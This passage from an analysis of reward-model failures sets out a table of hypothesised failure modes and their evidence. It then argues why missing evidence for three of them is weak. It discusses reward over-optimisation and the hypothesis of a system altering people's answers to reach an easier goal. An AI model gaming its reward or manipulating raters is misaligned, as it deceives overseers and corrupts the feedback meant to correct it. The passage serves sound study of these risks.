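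| Over-optimisation | Diverging reward models in Anthropic's research, but no similar measurements for a released product |
| The winner depends on how often each pair appears | Uneven counts on Chatbot Arena, but no demonstration that they changed the real winner |
| A selection rule neglects pairs that the reward model gets wrong | None |
| Raters' tastes move towards the model's outputs | None |
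| A system changes people's answers to get an easier goal | None |

The last three rows are weak evidence that these failures don't happen. Companies notice a problem when users complain or a tester senses something wrong, and they decide which episodes to publish. If a reward model misjudges a pair that the selection rule avoids, there may be no complaints. To find the error, a developer would have to collect answers about such pairs, and none of these reports describes doing so. To detect a change in raters' tastes, a developer would have to ask about the same old responses repeatedly over months.

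The absence of the last failure is less surprising, because the theory of rigging is about programs that learn their goal and act on it within a single run, and none of the systems described here did that.
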